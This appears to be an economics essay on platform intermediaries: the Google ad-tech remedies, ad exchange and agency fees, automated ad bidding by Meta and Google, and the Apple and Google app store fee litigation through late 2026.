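The Department of Justice and 17 states wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX, and later its ad server, DFP. Judge Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026 in a two-page order (PPC Land, 2026). In her opinion, which the court unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She instead ordered changes in how the products connect. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the main changes require AdX to send live bids to rival ad servers, and both AdX and DFP to work with Prebid, the open-source standard for header bidding. Google must also share data with competitors and stop its bidding software favouring its own products.

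Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, is critical of the remedies. The orders last six years, though the plaintiffs asked for fifteen. DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, is exempt from the data-sharing and connection rules. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will have to enforce the rest, and Montoya notes that Google had tended to replace each practice its customers disliked with a new one.

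The judge also declined to order a sale partly because AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of ads on the open web. Montoya thinks this repeats a mistake from the separate Google search case, in which another judge expected AI to challenge a monopoly that has since held up well. The argument is also odd. If people get answers from an assistant and visit fewer websites, there will be less ad space to auction, but Google could still keep a fifth of the shrinking market, and publishers would bear most of the loss.

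The September order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised the decision but left open an appeal against the refusal to order a sale. Google had said in April 2025 that it would appeal the part it lost.

### Cost, opacity or tying

The innocent explanation for why fees stayed so high after software took over the selling is that the work is expensive. In the CMA's data, buying tools that offered little more than the software charged between 4 and 16 per cent, while those that also managed campaigns or did elaborate targeting charged 20 to 42 per cent. The fee on each ad is also tiny in absolute terms. Arete Research, an investment research firm, complained to the CMA that share trading, by comparison, costs less than 1 per cent. The CMA replied that if the average share trade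 is worth a hundred times as much as one ad, as Arete had assumed, a 35 per cent fee on the ad equals only about a third of 1 per cent of the value of the trade.

That reply shows that the fees are small in pence, but not that they match the costs, and the CMA's fee analysis had no figures for the cost of running an auction. A percentage fee fits the cost explanation badly. An exchange that charges 20 per cent collects 20p on a thousand ads sold for £1 and £2 on a thousand sold for £10, although the auctions need much the same computing. Fees on expensive ads might subsidise the auctions for cheap ones, but it would still be a coincidence if the percentage needed to cover costs had stayed exactly the same through ten years of falling computing costs and rising volumes.

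Rivals' fees don't settle the matter either. Exchanges charged between 8 and 25 per cent, with an average of 16. Competition might produce those rates, or small exchanges might be able to charge them because the market leader charges 20 per cent and they need only undercut it slightly.

Opacity, the explanation publishers favour, may partly explain Google Ads' fee, since until 2020 neither advertisers nor publishers could see what the tool kept. But publishers could always see AdX's rate, and that was the fee that stayed the same. PwC's tracing studies suggest that fees across the whole chain also changed little as transparency improved. Between 2020 and 2023, the share of spending that couldn't be traced fell by 12 points, while known fees fell by only two. The two studies used different samples, so they can't prove that transparency has no effect on fees, but they offer no sign that it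 lowers them.

Tying explains the AdX fee best. Suppose a newspaper is selling a thousand ad impressions. An advertiser using Google Ads bids £2 for them, and that bid arrives only through AdX, which charges 20 per cent. The best bid on a rival exchange, which charges 10 per cent, is £1.50. The newspaper would get £1.60 from AdX and £1.35 from the rival, so it picks AdX despite the higher fee, and would do so until the fee passed 32.5 per cent. If the £2 bid could also reach the rival exchange, the newspaper would get £1.80 there, and AdX would have to cut its fee to 10 per cent to keep the business.

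Exchange software was never scarce, but publishers largely depended on Google's exchange, AdX, for bids from advertisers who used Google Ads, although Google Ads also bid on some other exchanges. Google collected the rent on that demand through AdX. Header bidding tested this more or less by accident. By 2018, over 65 per cent of the top thousand British sites were using it. The extra competition raised the price publishers got for each ad but did not lower AdX's fee, presumably because the new auctions lacked the demand that publishers most wanted.

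The American remedy will be a better test. Google Ads may no longer steer bids to AdX unless that serves the advertiser's instructions, so other exchanges should be able to offer much of the same demand. If AdX's 20 per cent take rate falls over the next six years, the tie was keeping it high. If the rate doesn't change even though the rules are properly enforced, the cost explanation will look stronger.

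For AI, this suggests that automating a task lowers an intermediary's take rate only if rivals can reach the same customers. A cheap AI agent that buys ads as well as an agency does will compete away the agency's fee, because any agent can do the buying. Greater capability alone won't let it compete away AdX's fee, because it would also need to reach AdX's customers.

### The ads with no take rate

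The CMA found its clearest evidence of market power in the ads on Google's own search pages. Thornton and colleagues compared Google's and Bing's prices for the top ad on the same searches, using all three to four billion searches people in Britain made on the two engines in one week of 2020. Google's price per click was 30 to 40 per cent higher.

A click from Google might be worth more to advertisers, for instance if its users are more likely to buy. The study therefore also compared what the winner paid with what it had bid, assuming that a bid shows roughly what the click is worth to the advertiser. Google collected a larger part of the bid than Bing did, by 20 to 30 per cent on phones and 10 to 20 per cent on desktop computers. This is reasonable evidence that Google keeps more of the surplus, though advertisers may shade their bids differently on the two engines, and Bing's price is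 not necessarily a competitive one.

A premium of 30 to 40 per cent means that Bing would have charged 23p to 29p less for each pound spent on Google's top search ads. That difference is close to the 30 per cent that Google kept when it handled both ends of a publisher's sale, but it does not appear in any take rate. A regulator that looked only at fees would find Google's charges ordinary on the open web and find no charge on the search page, where Google has more power over price.

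Google's revenue has also shifted towards its own pages. In its annual reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, separately reports ad revenue from search, YouTube and Google Network, which covers ads Google places on other people's sites and apps. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Search and other | YouTube ads | Google Network | Network's share of ad revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
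| 2019 | 98.1 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 16% |
| 2022 | 162.5 | 29.2 | 32.8 | 15% |
| 2024 | 198.1 | 36.1 | 30.4 | 11% |

Google's network revenue fell by 7 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while its revenue from search and YouTube grew by 22 per cent. The network figures overstate what Google keeps, because it pays most of that revenue to publishers. In the CMA's British data for 2018, small sites kept 60 to 70 per cent of what Google earned from their ads, and large sites kept 70 to 80 per cent. If similar shares held worldwide in 2024, Google kept between $6 billion and $12 billion of its $30 billion in network revenue. Google also shares some YouTube revenue, and creators who carried ads on their videos received 60 to 70 per cent of the revenue from those ads. In search, Google pays phone makers and browsers to send it traffic, but it has no publishers to share the ad revenue with.

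These accounts don't show that automation caused the shift, since advertisers may have followed people from websites to apps and video, and Amazon has taken budgets too. The fees themselves matter little to Google's income. In 2024 Google's network revenue, before payments to publishers, was less than a sixth of its search revenue, so abolishing AdX's fee would hurt Google far less than a small fall in the price of a search click. Whoever negotiates that price for advertisers, often an agency in the case of large companies, therefore matters more to Google's profits than all the exchanges that undercut AdX.

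## Advertising agencies as a check on platforms, and what automated ad buying does to it

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1952 that the best check on economic power on one side of a market is power on the other side. He called this countervailing power, and pointed to trade unions facing large employers and chain stores facing large food companies. In advertising, agencies are the most likely source of this power. A big agency buys for many clients, some of whom would otherwise bid against each other, so it can lower the price that Google or Meta gets for a click.

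The powerful agency in the earlier ad-space example did not help its clients, because its own margin raised the total price. A real agency may do better, depending on how much it saves on ad space and how much of that saving it keeps.

### One agency, two rival clients

Decarolis and Rovigatti (2019), in *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, explain the mechanism with three advertisers who bid 4, 3 and 1 per click for the same ad slot on a page of search results. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so Google gets 3. If the two highest bidders use the same agency, it can withhold the bid of 3, or cut it to 1 or less, because that client was going to lose anyway. The same advertiser wins and the searcher sees the same ad, but Google gets 1.

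Google usually sells several ad slots on a page, and the price of each depends on the bids below it. One missing bid can therefore lower what the remaining advertisers pay, including those who use other agencies.

An agency that manages thousands of keywords can get a similar result by keeping its clients from bidding against each other. The American Economic Association's *The rise of advertising giants in the attention economy* (2021) gives the example of the hotel chains Marriott and Sheraton. Each can bid on searches for the other's name, which makes both pay more to appear on searches for their own. An agency that buys for both can have each bid only on its own name. It can also use Google's targeting settings, which can be as narrow as a single postcode and a quarter of an hour, to let two clients bid on the same keyword without competing in the same auction.

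### Forty million auctions

Decarolis and Rovigatti tested this on Google's American search ads from 2014 to 2017. They combined a directory of about 6,000 large online advertisers and their agencies with data on nearly 40 million keyword auctions. Agencies and other intermediaries handled about three quarters of the slots sold. Most agencies belonged to one of seven networks, which did their bidding centrally. The four largest (WPP, Omnicom, Publicis and IPG) had 74 per cent of search volume in 2017.

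They defined markets using software that grouped keywords first by meaning, so that "car" and "automobile" fell together, and then by which advertisers bid on them. The average market had 37 keywords and four advertisers. For each market, they calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, which sums the squares of the bidders' percentage shares. A market with ten equal networks would score 1,000, and one with a single network would score 10,000. A merger between two agencies with 11 per cent each adds 242 points.

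To estimate how concentration among agencies affects Google, Decarolis and Rovigatti used the 21 occasions in their data when a network bought an agency. Simply comparing concentrated markets with competitive ones would mislead, because when a product becomes fashionable, its sellers may all hire the agency that specialises in it while the price of its keywords rises for unrelated reasons. Purchases of agencies are less likely to have this problem. WPP, for example, is unlikely to have bought SHIFT Communications because of click prices in any one of the 1,049 markets where SHIFT had clients. Decarolis and Rovigatti predicted the rise in each market's concentration from the merging firms' earlier shares, and used only that predicted rise in their estimate.

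In the markets the mergers affected, concentration rose by 245 points on average, which implies an estimated 11.3 per cent fall in Google's revenue. Averaging over mergers instead of markets gives a rise of 120 points and a fall of 5.5 per cent. After a merger, clients also bid less often on their rivals' brand names, which is consistent with the hotel example.

Decarolis and Rovigatti attribute the fall in revenue to cheaper clicks, because the average price per click clearly fell while the number of searches and keywords did not clearly fall. They are probably right, but their price estimate alone implies a fall in revenue of only about 3 per cent for the same 245 points. Prices may have fallen further on the most popular keywords, or search volume may have dropped but the data are too noisy to confirm it.

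The result also depends on how markets are defined. When the directory's 23 industries were used instead, the estimated effect changed sign and became implausibly large. There is good reason to prefer narrow markets, since an industry contains many advertisers who never compete for the same click. In a separate check, people agreed with the software's groupings 80 to 90 per cent of the time in every industry except a miscellaneous one.

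### Buyer power or bid rigging

The 11.3 per cent is a short-run figure, because Google could respond. In May 2017 it introduced higher minimum prices that varied by keyword. It also cut the number of ad slots on the page and promoted its own bidding software. In the example above, a minimum price of 3 would reverse the whole price reduction the agency had achieved. It would also shut out the advertiser who bid 1, even though that advertiser shares an agency with no other bidder and did nothing to lower the price. Decarolis and Rovigatti expect small advertisers to bear much of the cost of such minimums.

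An agency that holds back one client's bid to help another acts like a bidding ring. Advertisers would break the law if they agreed to do this among themselves, but as Decarolis and Rovigatti read American and EU law, an independent agency may coordinate its clients' bids as it likes unless the clients hired it for that purpose.

Lower revenue for Google is therefore not plainly a gain for the public. In the example, 2 per click moves from Google to the winning advertiser. Shoppers gain if the advertiser cuts its own prices, which Decarolis and Rovigatti think likely because most advertisers face more competition than Google does. But the agency may keep part of the gain. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite fees of about 17 per cent of ad spending, though that figure comes from display ads. A typical market in their data has only two agency networks. An agency paid a percentage of spending also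 earns less when clicks get cheaper, unless the client buys more of them. The best argument for tolerating the practice is that Google has market power too, as the comparison with Bing's prices suggested.

Decarolis told the American Economic Association in 2021 that bidding tools supplied by platforms could be "quite dangerous" because they let advertisers bypass agencies, which could allow the platforms to keep their rents high. Google and Meta both now supply such tools.

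### What the tools decide

Advertisers on Facebook or Instagram used to make most of the decisions about a campaign themselves, or pay an agency to make them. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in order: choosing an objective, making the ads, choosing an audience (for example, women aged 30 to 40 who have clicked on ads for trainers), setting a budget, dividing it between ads and days, and choosing a bidding strategy.

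With Advantage+, Meta's automated product, the boot shop hands over a budget, a goal such as sales, and some product pictures. It can add a target, for example an average cost of £20 per sale. Meta's software then does the rest each time somebody opens Instagram:

1. It decides whether the shop's ad should compete for that person's attention at all.
2. It estimates how likely the person is to buy after seeing each version of the ad.
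3. It picks a version, and may first change the picture or the text.
4. It turns the estimate into a bid and enters the auction, which Meta also runs.
5. It records whether a sale followed and adjusts the next bid.

Google's Performance Max works similarly, but it also chooses where the ad runs. The shop supplies a goal, a budget, text and pictures, and Google divides the budget among search results, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other publishers' sites. Google also decides which searches suit the ad, so the shop no longer needs a list of keywords. Google keeps more of the money when the ad runs on its own results page than when it runs on a newspaper's site. An agency would compare the two placements for its client. There is no public proof that Google favours its own pages when dividing the budget, but a shop would have to rely largely on Google's own reports to check.

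These tools are already the normal way to buy ads. Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu report in *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (2023) that more than 80 per cent of Google's advertisers used automated bidding in 2023. According to CMA figures they quote, 90 to 100 per cent of Facebook's British advertisers were already using a default setting with no maximum bid in 2019.

### When the seller sets the buyer's bid

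Google earns 1 from the bids of 4, 3 and 1 with a shared agency, and 3 with independent bidders. If Google set the bids for all three advertisers, it could raise the losing bid to just under 4 and collect almost 4. Nobody has shown that Google or Meta does this. But the judge in the American search case found in 2024 that Google had raised ad prices by adjusting its auctions in small steps that advertisers found hard to detect.

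Most of the theory of automated bidding assumes that the software bids in the advertiser's interest. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard account, in which the software estimates what an ad is worth to the advertiser, v, and bids a fraction of that value. If the advertiser's only constraint is a budget, the bid is v/(1 + α). The software raises α when recent ads have cost more on average than the budget allows, and lowers it when they have cost less, so that the budget lasts. In auctions where an advertiser without a budget limit would do best to bid its true value, this rule buys the most valuable set of ads possible within the budget.

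The problem starts with the instruction the advertiser gives Meta. Suppose the boot shop earns £30 on each pair before paying for ads, and Meta can find it 100 sales at an ad cost of £10 each, 100 at £20, 100 at £30 and 100 at £40. The shop can set either the most it will pay for any one sale or an average cost per sale.

| The shop's instruction | Sales | Spending | Profit after ads |
|---|---|---|---|
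| Pay up to £30 for any sale | 300 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Keep the average at £20 | 300 | £6,000 | £3,000 |
| Keep the average at £25 | 400 | £10,000 | £2,000 |

With a target of £25, the last hundred sales cost the shop £40 each. It earns £30 on a pair, so it loses £10 on each of those sales, and Meta takes an extra £4,000. The target still looks safe because it is below £30. To know that £20 was the right target, the shop would need to know what the next sale would cost. A good agency would find this out by experiment, and Meta already knows it.

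The survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, all of Google, contains a more general version of this point. If every advertiser wants as many sales as possible and spends up to its budget or target, the platform's revenue equals the most a fully informed seller could have collected within those limits. Such advertisers keep only the return they asked for, so how much they keep depends on the target they set.

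Mehta and Perlroth (2023), also Google researchers, offer a reply in *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world*, where they consider a seller that can change its minimum price after seeing the bids. If the boot shop bids a maximum of £30, the seller can set the minimum at £30 and charge £9,000 for the same 300 sales, leaving the shop with no gain. If the shop instead asks for an average of £20, a £20 minimum would make the cheap sales more expensive, and the software could afford only 200 sales. The seller's revenue would drop from £6,000 to £4,000, so it leaves the minimum alone. A target can thus protect a buyer who doesn't trust the auction. Mehta and Perlroth add that their model covers a single encounter, and that audits and repeated dealing can also keep a seller honest.

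The argument requires both sides to agree on what counts as a sale, but Meta counts the sales. If a quarter of the people whose purchases Meta credits to an ad would have bought anyway, an average cost of £20 per recorded sale is £26.67 per additional sale.

An advertiser can also gain by giving the bidding software false information. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, give an example with two advertisers and four ad slots, in which an advertiser with a budget of 20 can end up with two slots for about 19. If it reports a budget of only 10, it wins three slots for 10. They expect the incentive to be weak where competition for every slot is intense, and *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites tests on real data that found little to gain from misreporting. Still, an agency could sell its skill in deciding what to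 report.

Bergemann and colleagues raise a different concern, that automated campaigns could increase the prices shoppers pay. In their model, the platform runs the whole campaign and sets the price each person sees in the ad. Shoppers can also look up every seller's ordinary price, so a seller could normally win customers from a rival by cutting its own. But in the campaign that earns the platform the most, the software adjusts the advertised offer to match any such cut, so the cut wins no customers. Sellers then raise their ordinary prices, and customers who buy off the platform pay more. Together, the platform and the sellers earn as much as a single firm that owned them all. Like the agency, the platform coordinates advertisers, but against their customers rather than against itself. The model assumes a monopoly platform that knows exactly what each shopper would pay, conditions far from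 those of a boot ad on Instagram.

### Better ads or weaker buyers

The best independent test of Advantage+ comes from Haus, an ad measurement company that analysed 640 experiments over 18 months, for brands spending an average of about $1 million a month on Meta. Each experiment switched ads off in some regions and compared total sales there with sales elsewhere, which avoids relying on Meta's count. According to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)*, Advantage+ beat manual campaigns in only 42 per cent of the tests. It brought in 12 per cent less extra revenue per dollar, even though brands spent 18 per cent less per day on it. Lower spending would normally raise the return, because ads reach the best prospects first, so the gap would probably be wider at equal spending.

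Olivia Kory, Haus's chief strategy officer, suggested that the software may be so good at finding buyers that it finds people who were about to buy anyway. Haus's clients are large, and it benefits if brands think they need tests. Its results also predate improvements to Andromeda, the model Meta uses to choose ads, so the current version may do better. Still, 42 per cent is a poor score for a product meant to make the agency's judgment unnecessary.

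Earlier evidence also suggests that human attention to campaigns improved returns. Tadelis and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, withheld ads from a random sample of users across more than 700,000 campaigns and found that each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue. Returns rose with experience, but only among advertisers who kept updating their campaigns. Firms that manage their ads carefully may be better run in other ways, so the updating may not have caused the higher returns.

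Meta reported that its average price per ad rose by 9 per cent in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the price was 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, and Meta showed 19 per cent more ads (Meta, 2026). In the third quarter the price was 14 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). A weaker dollar accounts for part of the first-quarter price increase. Meta's second-quarter release (2026) implies that first-quarter revenue would have grown by 29 per cent at constant exchange rates, compared with the reported 33 per cent.

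The price per ad can rise because ads work better or because buyers have less bargaining power, and we could tell which from the cost of an extra sale. Suppose a thousand ads cost the boot shop £10 and bring half a sale, so a sale costs £20. If the price rises by 14 per cent and each ad also sells 14 per cent more, a sale still costs £20, and Meta has earned the increase. If the ads sell no more than before, a sale costs £22.80, and Meta has taken £2.80 of the shop's margin on each sale.

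Meta's own evidence favours better ads as the explanation for rising prices. Advertisers who followed its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 per cent more conversions (sales, sign-ups or whatever else the campaign aims at) at the same cost each, and spent 9 per cent more than similar businesses that did not use them. The extra conversions should account for only about 5 per cent more spending, though the rest may have gone to other campaigns. A more serious problem is that Meta counted the conversions itself. Haus's method could test the explanation if it followed the same brands for several years while prices rose, but its comparison of automated with manual campaigns doesn't do this. The price figures are therefore consistent with the claim that automation weakens buyers, but they don't support it over the explanation that ads have improved.

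Higher ad prices have also not led to higher profits so far. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue was 26 per cent higher than a year earlier, but its operating profit fell by 37 per cent and its operating margin halved to 20 per cent. Without a $9.89 billion legal charge, operating profit would have risen by about 11 per cent, still much less than revenue. Meta was spending heavily on AI, so some of any gain from advertisers went to the companies that build its data centres and chips.

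### What is happening to the agencies

WPP's net revenue fell by about 10 per cent in 2025, while Meta showed 12 per cent more ads at a 9 per cent higher price. WPP's decline came partly from losing clients to other agencies, so these figures don't show how much money moved from WPP to Meta. Some agency job cuts also have other causes. Omnicom bought IPG in November 2025 and soon announced about 4,000 job cuts, mostly the ordinary result of merging two companies with the same departments.

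That merger should strengthen the agencies' bargaining position. If the two networks still had their 2017 shares of search volume, 14 and 19 per cent, their merger would add more than 500 points to a nationwide concentration index, twice the average rise in the study. Publicis is instead buying LiveRamp, which helps companies combine their customer data, for $2.2 billion. Both moves make sense for firms that expect routine work to become worthless. But agencies can bargain only with the money they control, and clients who move to Advantage+ or Performance Max take control of bidding away from the agency.

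Some advertisers have moved away from automation. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that the bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on an AI feature, and the bookseller has since turned off all such features. Exverus, a digital agency, said that Meta's AI had added links, translated text and made new images from brands' photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. The agency pulled live ads to remove the changes.

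Adweek, a trade magazine, reports that Meta's new commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, including through features that Meta switches on itself. Rijo could not check this account against the text of the terms. The earlier wording that Adweek quoted made advertisers responsible only if they had chosen to use the tools. The new terms shift less liability than they appear to, because Meta already limited its liability to the greater of $100 or a year's fees, and advertisers already had to cover claims by third parties.

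An agency that published an ad its client had never seen would have to answer for it, or would at least lose the client. Part of the boot shop's £2,000 fee therefore paid for somebody to check the ads and take the blame. If the shop uses Meta's free tool, it must check the ads itself or bear the risk, so it saves less than £2,000.

### Could an independent agent take the agency's place?

AI may also give buyers a new kind of representative. Meta's assistant did not improve the boot shop's bargaining position with Meta, but an independent agent that manages accounts on several platforms could. It could move the budget to Google or TikTok overnight if Meta's prices rose, and it would cost a small shop far less than a human agency. The platforms have begun to give such agents access. Rijo's *The week AI agents got the ad account* (2026) reports that X now offers ten tools that let an AI agent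 directly change a live, funded ad account, and Meta opened its own system to outside agents in July.

An agent that serves thousands of shops could also pool their results. Tadelis and colleagues note that a reliable test of whether ads work often costs more than a single advertiser can afford, so a small shop usually has to accept the platform's figures. The agent could run experiments like Haus's across all its clients and learn what a sale from Meta is really worth. Agency networks have long pooled data this way for large advertisers, but small advertisers have never had an equivalent.

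Lowering the price in the auction itself would be harder. An agent would need clients who compete with each other, and it would have to be able to set their bids. If thousands of boot shops used the same agent, it would have the power of an agency network, and competition authorities would want to know whether the shops had chosen it for that reason. The agent might lower prices even if nobody intended it to. *PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for testing bidding software from a platform's point of view, includes a minimum price because automated bidders may jointly lower their bids when sales are rare. Google raised its minimum prices in 2017, and any platform could respond to a popular agent in the same way.

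Platforms also choose which settings an outside agent can change. In the week that X's tools appeared, Meta limited how far an advertiser can lower its bid for a particular placement, such as one part of Instagram. An agent that may only supply a budget and a goal can't lower its bids at all, so its only threat is to take the money elsewhere. That threat is weak for many brands. Kory estimates that the typical Haus client would lose about 20 per cent of its revenue if it stopped advertising on Meta.

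## App stores: charging complementors instead of replacing them

Apple earns money from chess apps without writing any. It controls the App Store, where nearly all iPhone owners get their software, and keeps a share of what they spend inside the apps. A developer pays $99 a year to join. Apple then takes $3 of each $10 chess subscription she sells, or $1.50 if she qualifies for a lower rate. It takes nothing from boots sold through the boot shop's app, because the commission applies only to digital goods.

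The one-monopoly-profit argument suggests that Apple could collect the same money by charging more for the phone, but with a single phone price Apple could not charge heavy app spenders more than other owners. Spending on apps varies enormously. Apple's internal records, disclosed in court, show that 81 per cent of accounts spent nothing in the store in the third quarter of 2017. One per cent of iPhone gamers accounted for 64 per cent of that year's game spending, averaging $2,694 each. At 30 per cent, Apple earned about $800 that year from each of those players, roughly the price of a new phone. Farrell and Weiser gave price discrimination as a reason for a platform to control a complement, and Apple achieves it by controlling only the payment.

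Apple would soon lose its commission if developers could send customers elsewhere to pay. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, charges developers only 12 per cent in its own store. Apple therefore required apps to use its payment system for digital goods, and its "anti-steering" rules barred them from including buttons or links to any other way of paying. Developers couldn't email a cheaper offer to customers who had signed up through the app. American Express also stops shops from steering customers to other cards, but those customers already know about the other cards, whereas an iPhone user who saw a price of $10 might never learn that the developer's website charged $8.

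Apple also sells ads in the store's search results. Developers bid for the space and can bid on a rival's name, much as hotel chains do on Google. If the chess developer spends $2 on these ads for each $10 subscription she sells, Apple receives $5 of the $10, although its commission is still 30 per cent.

### Who gains when the fee falls

If Apple cut its commission on the chess subscription from 30 to 20 per cent, users' gain would depend on how much of the cut the developer passed on to them, as these figures show (rounded to the nearest cent).

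| | Price | Apple receives | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $10.00 | $3.00 | $7.00 |
| After, with no pass-through | $10.00 | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| After, with half passed through | $9.44 | $1.89 | $7.56 |
| After, with all passed through | $8.75 | $1.75 | $7.00 |

There is good reason to expect little or no pass-through. An extra subscriber costs the chess developer almost nothing, so her best price is the one that brings in the most revenue, whether she keeps 70 or 80 per cent of it. A developer who pays a fraction t of her revenue in fees and has a cost of c per customer sets her price as if she paid no fee and her cost were c/(1 − t). If c is zero, the fee doesn't affect her price. If c is $2, cutting the fee from 30 to 20 per cent lowers her effective cost from $2.86 to $2.50, and with linear demand she lowers her price by half the difference, or 18 cents.

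The pattern was similar in Europe. In March 2024 Apple offered developers lower rates in the EU to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. heise online's *Study* describes a dating app that kept its subscription price at €11.76 when Apple's commission fell from €3.53 to €2.35. Developers saved about €20.1 million in three months, and the five highest-earning developers did not change the prices of their most popular products.

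These figures come from an Apple-funded study by Choi, of the consulting firm Analysis Group, covering 41 million App Store transactions. Developers kept their prices the same or raised them more than 90 per cent of the time, and the 9 per cent of prices that fell were in line with the usual pattern. iDrop News' *Europe's Digital Markets Act Hasn't Lowered App Store Prices* points out that the study left out prices in rival app stores and on developers' own websites, where discounts are most likely. Three months is also a short time for prices to adjust. Developers lowered only a small minority of American prices when Apple cut its rate for small businesses, according to the same study, as quoted in Tsai's *Apple-Funded Study on EU Alternative App Store Business Terms*.

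Despite the funding, I expect an independent study would find much the same, since theory predicts it. But the result helps Apple less than Apple thinks, because if developers keep nearly all of a fee cut, they were probably bearing nearly all of the fee. In that case, the commission was mainly a transfer from complementors to the platform. Lower fees may still help users by making more apps worth building.

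### Epic v. Apple

Epic sued in 2020, after Apple removed Fortnite from the store. In 2021 a federal judge in Northern California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Apple had not broken federal antitrust law, but found that the store's operating margin was above 70 per cent, which she called extraordinarily high. Apple objected that it kept no separate accounts for the store, although its finance team had calculated a margin close to the one Epic's expert reached. The figure depends on how much of the cost of developing the iPhone's software is assigned to the store. Even so, it is the kind of evidence the British study of ad-tech fees lacked. At 70 per cent, about $2.10 of the chess developer's $3 is operating profit for Apple.

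The judge also found that Apple had never tied the 30 per cent rate to the value of its intellectual property. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her finding that the rate was above a competitive level. Other stores also advertise 30 per cent but often negotiate, and Amazon's effective rate was 18 per cent.

The judge found that Apple's anti-steering rules broke California's unfair competition law and ordered the company to let developers link to other ways of paying, but she did not cap the commission. When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links but charged 27 per cent on anything a user bought within seven days of tapping one.

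The rulings reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describe how it chose that number. The dating company Bumble had told Apple that handling its own payments cost more than the three points it would save, and Apple's own estimates agreed. Apple had also tried similar small discounts in the Netherlands and South Korea, where one developer in total had signed up by October 2022. Its staff estimated that links with no fee could cost it hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in revenue, while links with a 27 per cent fee would cost it tens of millions.

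Apple also made the links plain and put a full-page warning in front of them. Its staff had modelled how many customers would give up on the way to a website, which affects whether a link is worthwhile for a developer. Suppose taking payments costs the chess developer 5 per cent of a sale. With no fee on links, she keeps $9.50 of a $10 sale on her website, compared with $7 in the app, so she earns more through the link even if a quarter of her customers give up. With a 15 per cent fee, she keeps $8 and breaks even if one customer in eight gives up. With a 27 per cent fee, she keeps $6.80, so the link leaves her worse off even if nobody gives up.

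On 30 April 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt for wilfully violating her order and banned any commission on linked purchases. In December the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban went too far. It said that once the judge had approved a rate, Apple could charge for the costs that links genuinely require and receive some compensation for the intellectual property they directly use.

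In August 2026 Apple asked to charge commissions of 15 per cent on standard apps, 10 per cent on subscription renewals and some partner programmes, and 5 per cent on small businesses. MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Charge Developers Up to 15 Percent* (2026) notes that a fee limited to direct costs would be zero, and that Apple says such a fee would ignore the value it provides. The judge has not set a rate, so Apple still collects no commission on links in the United States.

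Apple has appealed the contempt finding to the Supreme Court, which will hear the case on 11 January 2027. According to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026), the justices will decide only whether a court can punish a company for violating the spirit of an order that did not mention the conduct. If Apple wins, it will have more freedom to charge for links again. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft have joined the states in supporting Epic.

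### Fees in late 2026

The table gives Apple's current rates. The European rates come from Apple's *Payment options on the App Store in the EU* and took effect on 1 October 2026. The reduced rates cover small businesses, certain partner programmes and subscriptions after their first year.

| How the user pays | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, through Apple | 30% | 15% |
| US, through a link to a website | 0% for now | 0% for now |
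| EU, through Apple | 26% | 15% |
| EU, through another processor inside the app | 20% | 10% |
| EU, through a link, within seven days | 15% | 10% |

A European developer who handles the payments herself still owes Apple 20 per cent, compared with the standard 26 per cent. The six-point difference is in effect Apple's price for processing the payment, so more than three quarters of the standard fee pays for something else. Part of that covers Apple's costs for hosting, app review and developer tools, and the rest is what Apple charges for access to iPhone users.

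Developers gain least from links on small purchases. If a card processor charges 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents, a common American price, a sale of $4.99 costs about 45 cents to process. A small developer who pays Apple 15 per cent keeps $4.24. She would keep about $4.30 after processing costs if the customer paid through a link with the proposed 5 per cent fee.

Google faced a different remedy after a jury found in 2023 that it had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps. Judge James Donato ordered it to open its Play store to rivals. Google and Epic later proposed a settlement, and in June 2026 Google began introducing new service fees and alternative payments in major markets, according to iClarified's *Google Opens Play Store to Alternative Payments Under Epic Settlement* (2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July, so the original order applies. Rival stores can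 now appear inside Google Play and offer its full catalogue by default, according to Tsai (2026), *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores*, which cites Ars Technica. In August the judge gave Google a week to remove the extra taps and warning screens that blocked rival stores, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*.

The court in Apple's case is trying to work out a fair price for access, while the court in Google's case is trying to give rivals the same apps and customers, which is also the aim of the ad-tech remedy. With the second approach, the judge doesn't have to set a price, but users still have to choose to open another store.

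Developers have recovered little of the app store fees they paid. Google agreed to pay £260 million to settle a £1 billion British claim over Play fees, without admitting wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *£260m Google settlement halts UK app developer trial 12 days early*, reports that £160 million goes to developers and £100 million to the funders and lawyers.

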